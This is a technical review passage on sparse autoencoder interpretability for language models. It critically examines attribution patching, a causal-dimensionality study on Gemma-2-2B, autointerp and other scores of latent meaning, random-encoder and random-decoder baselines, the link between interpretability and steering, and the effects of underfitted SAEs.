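Suppose the later layers use only the horizontal coordinate of the plane with three feature directions. In the dictionary with latents pointing right, left, up and down, the up and down latents each fire on a third of tokens, but switching them off doesn't change the output. In the dictionary that matches the true features, all three latents affect the output, because each direction has a horizontal part. So two of four latents affect the output in one SAE and all three do in the other, even though the model and text are the same.

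The same gap appears in real SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents on how well they capture patterns in the input and on how understandable their effect on the output is. Few latents scored high on both. Steering means pushing the model towards a concept by changing a latent, and it became two to three times more effective when they dropped latents with low output scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) concludes that making a causal claim requires intervening on the latent and measuring what changes.

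### Attribution patching

Activation patching directly tests how an internal activation affects the output. It uses two prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether John or Mary hands over a bag. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with its value from the other prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Each activation tested needs its own run, and one 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

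Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a cheaper estimate that covers all the activations at once:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every activation.
2. Run one backward pass on the prompt that receives the patch. This gives the gradient for each activation, which is how fast the output score changes as that activation changes.
3. For each activation, multiply the gradient by the difference between the two stored values.

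For an SAE latent, the natural comparison is with the latent switched off. The difference in activation is then the latent's own activation, so the estimated effect is that activation times the gradient.

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways it can miss an important component. The gradient may be almost zero at the starting point even though a larger change would matter, or a positive and a negative effect may nearly cancel, so that a small error in either one hides the total. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the nonlinear layers after the patched component. They left the extra error from an SAE's encoder to future work.

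*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$) between the estimated and exact effects of connections between components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's errors tend to repeat across prompts of the same task, so averaging over more text doesn't necessarily remove them. Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses and for small activations, but warns that it works badly for a whole residual stream.

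### Causal dimensionality

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used attribution patching to estimate how many dimensions of a layer affect the output. Their definition starts from the Jacobian $\mathbf{J}(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits (its scores for every possible next token) with respect to the layer's $d$ activation entries. They average its outer product over text and take the effective rank of the result:

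$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{J}(x)^\top \mathbf{J}(x)\big], \qquad \kappa = \text{effective rank}(\Sigma)$$

For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, $\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{v}$ is the average squared change in the logits per unit step along $\mathbf{v}$. When the later layers depend only on the horizontal coordinate of the plane, $\Sigma$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so $\kappa = 1$. $\kappa$ can't exceed $d$, which is 2,304 for Google's Gemma-2-2B.

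This definition weights all logits equally, so it differs slightly from influence on the prediction. For example, a direction that raises every logit by the same amount adds to $\Sigma$ but leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged.

Computing $\Sigma$ exactly takes $d$ backward passes per input, which Sarkar and Deka considered too much computation. Instead, they scored each latent by the average over text of its activation times its gradient, ignoring sign. They counted a latent as causal if its score reached a threshold $\varepsilon$. They repeated the count for SAEs of increasing width with the same threshold, fitted a curve that levels off, and used its plateau as an estimate of $\kappa$.

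Sarkar and Deka's output score is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's next-token distribution is from the original one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero in the unpatched run, where the two distributions are identical, so attribution scores computed there would all be zero. Sarkar and Deka's formula takes the gradient at a reference activation that they don't define. If the reference is the SAE's reconstruction, the scores depend partly on the SAE's reconstruction error.

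### The width sweep

The main experiment used the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and seven SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Their widths double at each step from 16,384 to 1,048,576, and Sarkar and Deka chose SAEs with similar L0. They ran the model on 200 prompts of up to 512 tokens from a sample of the Pile.

The number of latents that fired on more than one in 10,000 tokens grew by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number of causal latents grew by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427. Sarkar and Deka conclude that wider SAEs mostly add latents that represent something without affecting the output.

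| Width | Causal latents | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 37 |
| 32,768 | 240 | 73 |
| 65,536 | 171 | 143 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 512 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 893 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 |

The fitted curve is $N(m) = \kappa\,(1 - e^{-m/\tau})$ with $\kappa = 1{,}990$ and $\tau = 881{,}000$. The third column follows from those two values. Sarkar and Deka fitted only the four largest widths, because the count falls to a minimum at a width of 65,536. They attribute the dip to feature splitting but did not save the decoder directions needed to test this.

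The four fitted points don't level off. The last doubling of width multiplied the count by 1.87, more than the previous doubling did. A straight line with a free intercept has as many parameters as the curve but less than a third of its squared error, and it has no ceiling. The estimated ceiling of 1,990 therefore comes largely from choosing a curve that must level off.

The bootstrap interval for $\kappa$ runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is more than twice the maximum the definition allows. Dividing by the constant $d$ gives an interval of 0.24 to 2.23 for the ratio $\kappa/d$, which has the same relative uncertainty. Sarkar and Deka call their estimate of 1,990 for $\kappa$ an order-of-magnitude figure but treat the ratio, which is between 0.77 and 0.86 in their two fits, as the robust result.

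They also report a participation ratio of about 280, which barely changes with width. This result is more robust than 1,990 because it requires no threshold or fitted curve. They computed it from the latents' scores, not from the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, so it indicates that a few hundred latents account for most of the attribution at every width. It doesn't measure the number of directions that matter.

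### Can a count of latents estimate a count of eigenvalues?

Sarkar and Deka argue that if the SAE is wide enough, the number of features whose scores pass the threshold should approach the number of eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ above some cutoff. They reason that every direction that affects the output eventually gets a decoder column whose score passes the threshold, and that directions without an effect never pass.

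The argument leaves out a requirement that each direction get only one latent. Suppose each feature in the plane is active on a third of tokens at strength 1, and the output is the horizontal coordinate. The three correct latents then have average effects of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A latent counts as causal if its average effect is at least 0.1. If each latent is split into equal copies that each handle an equal share of its tokens, there are 3, 2, 3 and 0 causal latents at widths 3, 6, 9 and 12, although the output depends on one dimension throughout.

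Sarkar and Deka also ran the sweep on Gemma Scope's standard SAEs, whose L0 varies with width, and the count for the large SAEs reached 28,801 in a layer with only 2,304 dimensions. They explain that several latents can pass the threshold along one causal direction and that a higher L0 raised the scores. Both explanations are reasonable, but the first also applies to the SAEs with matched L0. Their counts stayed below 2,304, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

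The number of eigenvalues above a cutoff can exceed the effective rank, even when the count is exact, so it isn't always a lower bound as Sarkar and Deka claim it is. For example, normalised eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective rank of 2.56, but all four are above a cutoff of 0.05.

Matching L0 creates a different difficulty. Adding up the scores of all latents gives the average total effect per token, which is roughly L0 times the average effect $\bar{e}$ of one active latent. Since each causal latent contributes at least $\varepsilon$ to that total,

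$$N_{\text{causal}} \leq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_i \text{score}_i \approx \frac{L_0\,\bar{e}}{\varepsilon}$$

If L0 is fixed and $\bar{e}$ doesn't grow, this ceiling is the same at every width, regardless of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. A wider SAE spreads the same total over more latents, so more of them fall below a fixed threshold, even if each has as large an effect as before when it fires. This could account for part of the gap between the number of latents that fire and the number counted as causal.

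The result depends heavily on the threshold. Sarkar and Deka specified in advance that the causal count should grow less than tenfold at four or more of five thresholds. It did so at only three, and they report the test as failed. At a tenth of the usual threshold, the causal count grew 21.4-fold, faster than the firing count. In an appendix, they report growth of only 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds down to a quarter of the usual one. This conflicts with the main test, where growth was already 12.3-fold at three tenths of the usual threshold.

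Rare latents may also have had little chance of receiving a score. Sarkar and Deka restricted the attribution calculation to the last token of each prompt. If this means they scored latents only at that token, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has about a 2% chance of firing at one or more of the 200 positions. A single example can test only a small share of latents. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 Gemma Scope latents across 26 layers received a nonzero attribution score on each example.

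Computing the Jacobian directly would avoid the SAE. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed it from the middle block to the last block of Gemma-2-2B and three other models on 96 prompts, so a sample of similar size looks feasible. The available direct estimates are low. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank of the map to the final residual stream fell from about 436 through the last layer alone to 6.7 through all layers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counted the singular values above a cutoff in the map to the logits and found 57 in a Llama model and 139 in a Qwen model.

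These values are compatible with 1,990 because $\kappa$ averages over inputs. If the output depends on the horizontal coordinate for one input and the vertical coordinate for another, each Jacobian has rank 1 but their average outer product has rank 2. Still, these values make it more important to measure $\kappa$ directly before concluding that a model uses most of a layer's dimensions.

### Results that follow from the threshold

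Sarkar and Deka set the threshold at the 98th percentile of scores in the narrowest SAE. Two percent of 16,384 latents is 328, so the narrowest SAE always has 328 causal latents. When they compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, they set the percentile separately for each model and again got 328 both times. They acknowledge that the calibration makes these counts equal, but in the abstract they still present the equality as evidence that $\kappa$ doesn't grow with model size. The count was also 328 at each of eight layers for the same reason, although the threshold was 20 times lower at layer 23 than at layer 1.

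The remaining evidence for invariance is that the two models' scores have similarly shaped distributions. Moving both thresholds up or down by up to a factor of ten kept the ratio of the two counts between 0.95 and 1.00. The similarity is real, but Sarkar and Deka concede that testing one SAE width per model can't show where either count levels off.

They then tested two models from other families, again with one width each and the 98th percentile as the threshold. They report the inert fraction, the share of firing latents that aren't causal:

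| Model | Width | Share of latents that fire | Causal latents | Inert fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 97.5% | 328 | 97.95% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 93.5% | 2,622 | 97.86% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 42.0% | 1,311 | 95.23% |

If a share $u$ of latents fires and the threshold always selects 2% of the width, the inert fraction is $1 - 0.02/u$. This formula reproduces all three values to within rounding. Sarkar and Deka attribute Pythia's lower value to the 58% of its latents that hardly ever fire, and the formula confirms this. But the formula also implies that Gemma and LLaMA match closely because both SAEs have few dead latents. An SAE trained on random vectors would give about the same inert fraction if it had as few dead latents.

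Comparing counts across several widths is more informative because the threshold fixes only the first count. When width increased 16-fold, the causal count grew by a factor of 1.32 for TopK SAEs, 1.43 for JumpReLU and 1.56 for standard ReLU. Growth was slow under all three activation rules, though the ceiling on total scores could slow it in each case.

### Replacing the encoder or decoder

Sarkar and Deka tested what the causal count depends on by replacing parts of the narrowest SAE while keeping the threshold fixed. With a random encoder and the trained decoder, nearly every latent fired, and the count rose from 328 to 3,040. They conclude that the trained encoder mainly keeps latents off.

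The experiment shows a problem with using the count of causal latents to estimate $\kappa$. The language model and its Jacobian were the same throughout, so $\kappa$ was too, and the large change in the count came from the SAE. The reverse control is further evidence of this problem, because random decoder directions still gave 225 causal latents, so most of the count didn't require learned directions.

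In a toy test, Sarkar and Deka trained 24 SAEs on 64-dimensional data with 500 features, 50 of them known to be causal. None of the SAEs recovered a single causal direction, even though a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.3. In 64 dimensions, 500 random directions would include at least one that close to any given target about 98% of the time. The failure may therefore come from a fault in the test or a very small set of candidate latents, so it is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

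The attribution scores do identify some latents relevant to a specific task. Samuel Marks and colleagues had identified 56 latents in Pythia-70M that matter for subject-verb agreement. The top 5% of scores included 55 of them on prompts for that task, but only 4% of them on general text. Marks and colleagues also relied on attribution patching, so the overlap is partly a result of using the same approximation in both analyses.

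The scores matched the effects of exact interventions in some tests but not others. Across 1,000 latents, their rank correlation with exact activation patching was 0.838, and it was above 0.95 among the top-scoring 5%. The correlation was only 0.36 when Sarkar and Deka set latents to zero, which is the intervention that activation times gradient approximates.

### Latents that don't fire for their feature

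A latent can also fail a causal test by staying off when it should fire. Bal tested for this in a July 2026 audit of the toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. Bal matched each of the 22 features that the network represents well to the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign. Bal then presented the feature alone, set the latent to zero and measured the change in the network's output. Bal calls a latent "causally inert" if it never fires when its matched feature is present. Sarkar and Deka's inert latents do fire but score below the threshold, so the two rates measure different things.

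In a TopK SAE with $k = 4$, 2 of the 22 matched latents were inert. In a poorer SAE with $k = 13$, 17 of 22 were. The abstract describes these 17 as 77% of the features that pass a standard recovery test, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but by the paper's own account only one of them passed it. After Bal retrained both SAEs with fully deterministic code, 3 of the 18 features recovered by the poorer SAE were inert (17%), compared with 9% for the better SAE, so 77% shouldn't be treated as a typical rate.

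The two inert matches in the better SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999. Each involved two features that point in opposite directions along one axis. The encoder passes only positive values, so the matched latent fired every time one feature was present and never for the other. Switching the latent off therefore had no effect on the second feature, but forcing it to a negative value increased that feature's output strongly and specifically. A latent can thus fail a test of whether it detects a feature and still pass a test of whether its direction can change that feature.

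Ignoring sign here may make the SAE look worse than it is. A latent that never takes negative values can't reconstruct the opposite feature, so if the SAE reconstructs that feature, it must use other latents. Matching by signed direction might find them.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 hand-written concepts. Because GPT-2 small's true features aren't known, he estimated each concept's direction from example prompts and lowered the required cosine similarity to 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a latent that met this threshold, and for one of the 7 (14%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to 58%), the matched latent never fired. A single latent was the closest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

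## How is the meaning of a feature measured?

Researchers score a latent's meaning using the text that activates it, the tokens it promotes, the other latents active alongside it, or a concept that someone has already labelled. Knowing that a latent affects the output is not enough to determine what it means.

One latent can serve as an example for all of these. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) lists the ten tokens that latent 0 of an SAE for layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes most. They include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", so we will call latent 0 the freezer latent.

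### Predicting activations from a description

The most common score is automated interpretability, or autointerp. It has four steps:

1. Collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second language model, along with held-out passages, and ask which ones activate the latent.
4. Compare its answers with the latent's real activations.

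*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used 100 held-out passages for each latent, 50 that activate it and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share of passages the second model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the freezer latent is described as "words about cold and refrigeration". If the second model picks out 45 of the 50 activating passages and rejects 48 of the 50 others, the score is 0.93.

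A description that is too broad can still score well when it is tested against random passages. Suppose the freezer latent fires on 0.1% of passages, and another 1% mention temperature without activating it. The description "anything about temperature" would correctly classify about 99.5% of the passages in a balanced test, but in ordinary text only one in eleven passages that mention temperature would activate the latent.

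Autointerp also does not use the decoder, so the latent that points up in the plane would get a perfect score as a detector of feature 1.

### Comparing the output tokens

Liu and Deng's method needs no text at all. It multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its final activations into logits:

$$\text{token scores} = \mathrm{FinalNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\,W_U$$

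FinalNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The ten highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent promotes most, and three metrics measure how well they belong together:

- Cosine similarity among the ten tokens' embeddings. The freezer latent scores 0.42.
- Similarity of spelling, based on how many single-character edits turn one token into another. The freezer latent scores 0.32.
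- Entropy over the top 100 tokens, which is low when the latent mostly promotes one or a few of them. The freezer latent scores 0.08.

None of these metrics measures only meaning. Another latent in the same SAE promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC", and its cosine similarity is 0.48, higher than the freezer latent's, even though those tokens share little besides letters. Conversely, a latent that promoted "ice", "cold" and "winter" could fail the spelling metric despite having an obvious meaning.

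Liu and Deng classify a latent as semantic if it passes all three metrics. They set each threshold at that metric's median in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's latents pass each one. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of latents pass all three in both Gemma models they tested. That share depends on the thresholds, so it doesn't measure how many latents are meaningful.

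The output test can also miss latents whose meaning lies on the input side. In the earliest layers of Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents pass it. Liu and Deng also ran a test that instead compares the encoder's directions with the embeddings of input tokens. The pass rate on this test is high in those layers and falls to almost zero after the first third of the model.

### Activation coherence

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, look at what else is active when a latent fires. If $B_n$ is the set of latents active on input $n$, the score of latent $k$ is the average overlap between pairs of inputs that activate it:

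$$s_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|B_n \cap B_{n'}|}{|B_n \cup B_{n'}|}\right]$$

A latent counts as active when it exceeds its own mean activation on the training data. Suppose two passages activate the freezer latent. One also activates latents for kitchens and prices, and the other also activates latents for kitchens and repairs. The passages share two of the four latents, freezer and kitchens, so this pair contributes 0.5.

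Filus and Pokuciński tested the score only on images, with SAEs for the vision model DINOv3 and the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP2, so how well it works on a text-only language model is unknown. It could penalise a latent for "cold" that correctly fires in recipes, weather reports and physics textbooks, because those contexts have little else in common. The lowest possible value also depends on L0. Two inputs that share only latent $k$ have an overlap of 1/19 if each has 10 active latents, but 1/127 if each has 64. Adding an exact duplicate of every latent to an SAE would leave the score unchanged, because the shared set and the combined set would both double in size.

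They have good reason to avoid embeddings. An existing score averages the cosine similarity between embeddings of the images that activate a latent. The average cosine between any two images is 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, so the score is higher with CLIP's embeddings even when the latents are no more coherent. The freezer latent's 0.42 is likewise hard to interpret without knowing the average cosine between random tokens in that model.

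### Sparse probing

In sparse probing, researchers start with a labelled concept and look for latents that match it. For example, they might take passages labelled by whether they are about refrigeration, find the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups, and train a simple classifier on only those latents. If the groups are equal in size and the freezer latent fires on 80% of refrigeration passages and 2% of the others, a classifier using only that latent is right 89% of the time.

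A high accuracy at $k = 1$ means one latent captures most of the concept. The result depends on which concepts someone chose to label. The standard version in SAEBench uses 5 datasets, while a later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

### The coherence of a dictionary

"Coherence" has an unrelated meaning in sparse coding theory. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest cosine between any two of its directions, usually ignoring sign. For the three directions at 120 degrees, it is 0.5. A low value is better here because directions that overlap less are easier to tell apart.

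Semantic coherence describes a single latent, while dictionary coherence describes the whole set of directions. If an SAE had two identical copies of the freezer latent, its dictionary coherence would be 1, the worst possible value, but each copy would have the same semantic scores as the original. A set of random orthogonal directions has a dictionary coherence of 0, but its latents might all be meaningless.

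### Random autoencoders

A useful score should be clearly lower for an SAE that has learned less. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by comparing a normal SAE with three whose training was restricted. All were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. The first restricted SAE had fixed random decoder directions. In the second, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder directions, and training could adjust only its activation thresholds and decoder.

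They also included a test of causal editing called RAVEL. It swaps latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended change happens and how often the other facts survive. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | FVU | Sparse probing ($k = 1$) | Causal editing |
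|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.148 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.215 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.430 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.525 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 on autointerp, and the one with the near-random decoder averaged 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics can't establish that features are meaningful.

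The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The abstract compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each metric, so the baseline score of 0.69 for probing comes from the random decoder, while the 0.73 for editing comes from the near-random one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. Across three sites and three random seeds, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. The other 19 are weak evidence of equal performance because there were only three seeds.

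The near-random decoder can also align with features much more closely than a fully random one. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically reaches about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has almost no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any random starting point, which rules out near-perfect alignment but not this partial alignment.

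More importantly, the SAE with the frozen decoder had a normally trained encoder, and the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. Autointerp and sparse probing use only this information, so freezing the decoder hardly tests them. The relevant baseline for autointerp is the SAE with a random encoder, where only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Chanin's controls separate the SAE's encoder from its decoder more cleanly. He took a published SAE for the same layer and either shuffled its decoder directions among the latents or replaced its weights with random ones, keeping L0 about the same.

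| SAE | Autointerp | Sparse probing ($k = 5$) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Autointerp and sparse probing detect a random encoder but not a scrambled decoder. An SAE could therefore score well on both even if every latent wrote the wrong direction back into the model. The random encoder still scores 0.69 on autointerp and 0.74 on sparse probing, so these are more sensible baselines than 0.5. The scores are this high partly because sparse probing selects the best of thousands of latents, and some random directions will correlate with a concept by chance.

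Causal editing detects the shuffled decoder, but its scores also need a baseline. An edit that changes nothing gets 0 for the intended change and 1 for preserving other facts, which averages to 0.5. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. The scores are close at that site because the trained SAE barely worked for editing, so the comparison provides little evidence about random directions.

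### Random transformers

A different control randomises the language model's weights and trains the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that SAEs find features even in transformers with no learned structure.

An SAE can get a high autointerp score even on a transformer with random weights, because the transformer still gives every token its own vector, and much of that vector remains in the residual stream. For example, a latent could activate only on the token "freezer", and the description "the word freezer" would predict its activations very well. That description would be true, but it would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned. A high autointerp score is therefore evidence of a learned feature only to the extent that it exceeds the score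 the same procedure gives on a random model.

### Noise and agreement with known features

When comparing two SAEs, it helps to know how much scores vary between runs on the same SAE. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread in scores, he calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be before it is probably real.

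| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerp, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing ($k = 1$) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes ($k = 1$) | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 latents per SAE, in a single run. In Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the standard deviation for the original SAE was 0.010. The gap of 0.02 that Korznikov and colleagues found between the trained SAE and the near-random decoder is therefore small enough to be noise, in either direction.

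A repeatable score can still fail to distinguish between SAEs. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and, for each metric, compared the spread in their scores with the fluctuation between training checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and only 1.8 for autointerp. He then trained four similar SAEs, the kind researchers usually compare, from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished them reliably: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes at two settings, and causal editing. The average correlation between different metrics' rankings was 0.44 for the dissimilar SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones.

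Testing whether a score tracks the true features requires data whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated such data, using 3,200 features of very unequal frequency to produce activations in 100 dimensions. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most frequent ones, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations (an FVU of about 0.29).

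Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on a synthetic model with 16,384 features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. He measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones and compared this with its benchmark scores. On tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn, sparse probing scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the directions matched, which is fairly good evidence that sparse probing measures something real. But the scores can get too close to the maximum to distinguish SAEs. When probes used 16 latents, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although the average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

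Two other SAEBench metrics did much worse. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether switching off latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier, and it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether switching off latents damages one classifier without damaging related ones. At its usual setting, its scores did not correlate with the true match. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

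Researchers can't use this test to check autointerp, the most widely used score of meaning, because the known features are synthetic and have no meaning to describe in words.

### Does interpretability predict usefulness for steering?

If a latent's description is right, pushing the model's activations along the latent's direction should produce text about the concept described. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher autointerp scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, across three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels.

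Each SAE received an average autointerp score from 1,000 latents and a steering score from 100 of them. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is low if any one is low.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the two scores rank a pair of SAEs in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and was indistinguishable from zero at higher L0.

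Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. Some of the gain may come from trying several groups of latents for each SAE and keeping the group that steered best. After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. They suggest that interpretability may even hurt steering among the best steering latents, but none of the negative correlations they report after selection is statistically significant.

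Wang and colleagues recalculated the steering score on the selected latents but kept the interpretability score of the whole SAE. They therefore compared how clear an SAE's latents are on average with how well a selected few of them steer, so the drop to 0.08 also doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant for the selected latents. Testing whether clearer latents steer better would require scoring both properties on the same latents.

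A weak relationship between autointerp scores and steering performance would be expected anyway, because autointerp describes what activates a latent, and Arad and colleagues had already found that few latents are good at both detecting a concept and steering the model's output. The study is strong evidence against choosing an SAE for steering by its autointerp score, but much weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong.

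### Can a score be right about a single latent?

These scores may still be useful for judging the description of a single latent, even if they are a poor way to rank SAEs. In the plane example, the SAE with latents for only two of the three features is a bad SAE, but both latents respond cleanly and can be described correctly. Even the high-scoring latents of a random encoder may have accurate descriptions. Activations carry a lot of information about the text, so a random direction can respond to, for example, expressions of time.

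This reply seems right, but it supports only a narrow claim. The description can be accurate about when the latent fires even if the latent doesn't match anything the model represents. The claim is also less certain for a single latent than for the average. When Chanin rescored the same 1,000 latents with different seeds, their mean score had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the errors are independent between latents, the standard deviation for a single latent's score is about 0.06.

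A description of a latent is more trustworthy if it predicts the latent's activations on difficult passages. If the description is "refrigeration", for example, these could be passages about temperature that don't involve refrigeration. The description should also predict how switching the latent off changes the model's output.

Liu and Deng provide some evidence of the latter kind. A language model that wasn't shown their classifications agreed closely with them on whether a latent's tokens form a coherent group (Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then switched off 100 semantic latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the prompts that activated them most, and measured the logit of each latent's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 when they removed a non-semantic latent that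 was active at the same position and matched for size.

So there is reason to think that the freezer latent really does promote words about cold. The test was somewhat easy to pass, though, because Liu and Deng measured the token that the latent's direction promotes most, where an effect is most likely. They also took the latent's meaning from its decoder weights, so the result doesn't validate descriptions that autointerp derives from activating text.

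A more direct test would compare latents with equally high autointerp scores from a trained SAE and from one with a random encoder. It would use each latent's description to predict the effect of switching that latent off, then check how often the predictions were correct. If predictions were clearly more accurate for the trained SAE, that would mean its descriptions capture something about the model's computation that autointerp scores don't measure.

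## What does an underfitted autoencoder do to the measurements?

An SAE can underfit because it trained on too little data, many of its latents died, or the activations contain structure that a sparse sum of directions can't express. That structure stays in the reconstruction error. Each of these causes can change the effective-feature count $F$, but not always in the same direction.

### Missing features and blurred latents

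Suppose an SAE misses a group of features that would have had a share $s$ of total activation. Let $F_{\text{cap}}$ be the effective count of the captured features and $F_{\text{miss}}$ that of the missing group. If adding the missing features leaves the captured ones in the same proportions, the complete count is

$$F_{\text{full}} = e^{h(s)}\, F_{\text{cap}}^{\,1-s}\, F_{\text{miss}}^{\,s}, \qquad h(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$$

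Suppose an SAE captures 1,000 equally active features that should account for 90% of the activation, but misses 10,000 equally active features that should account for the other 10%. It gives $F = 1{,}000$, when capturing every feature would give $F = 1{,}743$. The plain number of features drops more, from 11,000 to 1,000, and the order-2 count drops less, from 1,233 to 1,000.

Rare features are the most likely to be missing. A feature that occurs once per million tokens appears about 5 times in 5 million training tokens and 500 times in 500 million. But missing a common feature can raise $F$. In the earlier example, one latent with half of the activation cuts $F$ from 1,000 to 63, so an SAE that missed that feature would give 1,000.

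Half-trained latents can also raise $F$, because a latent that responds weakly to many features instead of strongly to one makes the activation shares more even. In the earlier case, 10 common features have 90% of the activation and 1,000 rare ones have 10%, so $F$ is 21.9. If half of the total activation instead spreads evenly over all 1,010 latents, $F$ rises to 245, although the language model is the same.

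These effects follow from the formula, but experiments are needed to determine which of them dominates in a real undertrained SAE. Sarkar and Deka's random encoder made nearly every latent fire, which is indirect evidence that untrained latents spread activation widely.

### Too little training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activation tokens. They used three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and four SAE designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). For the three smaller budgets, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activation stream.

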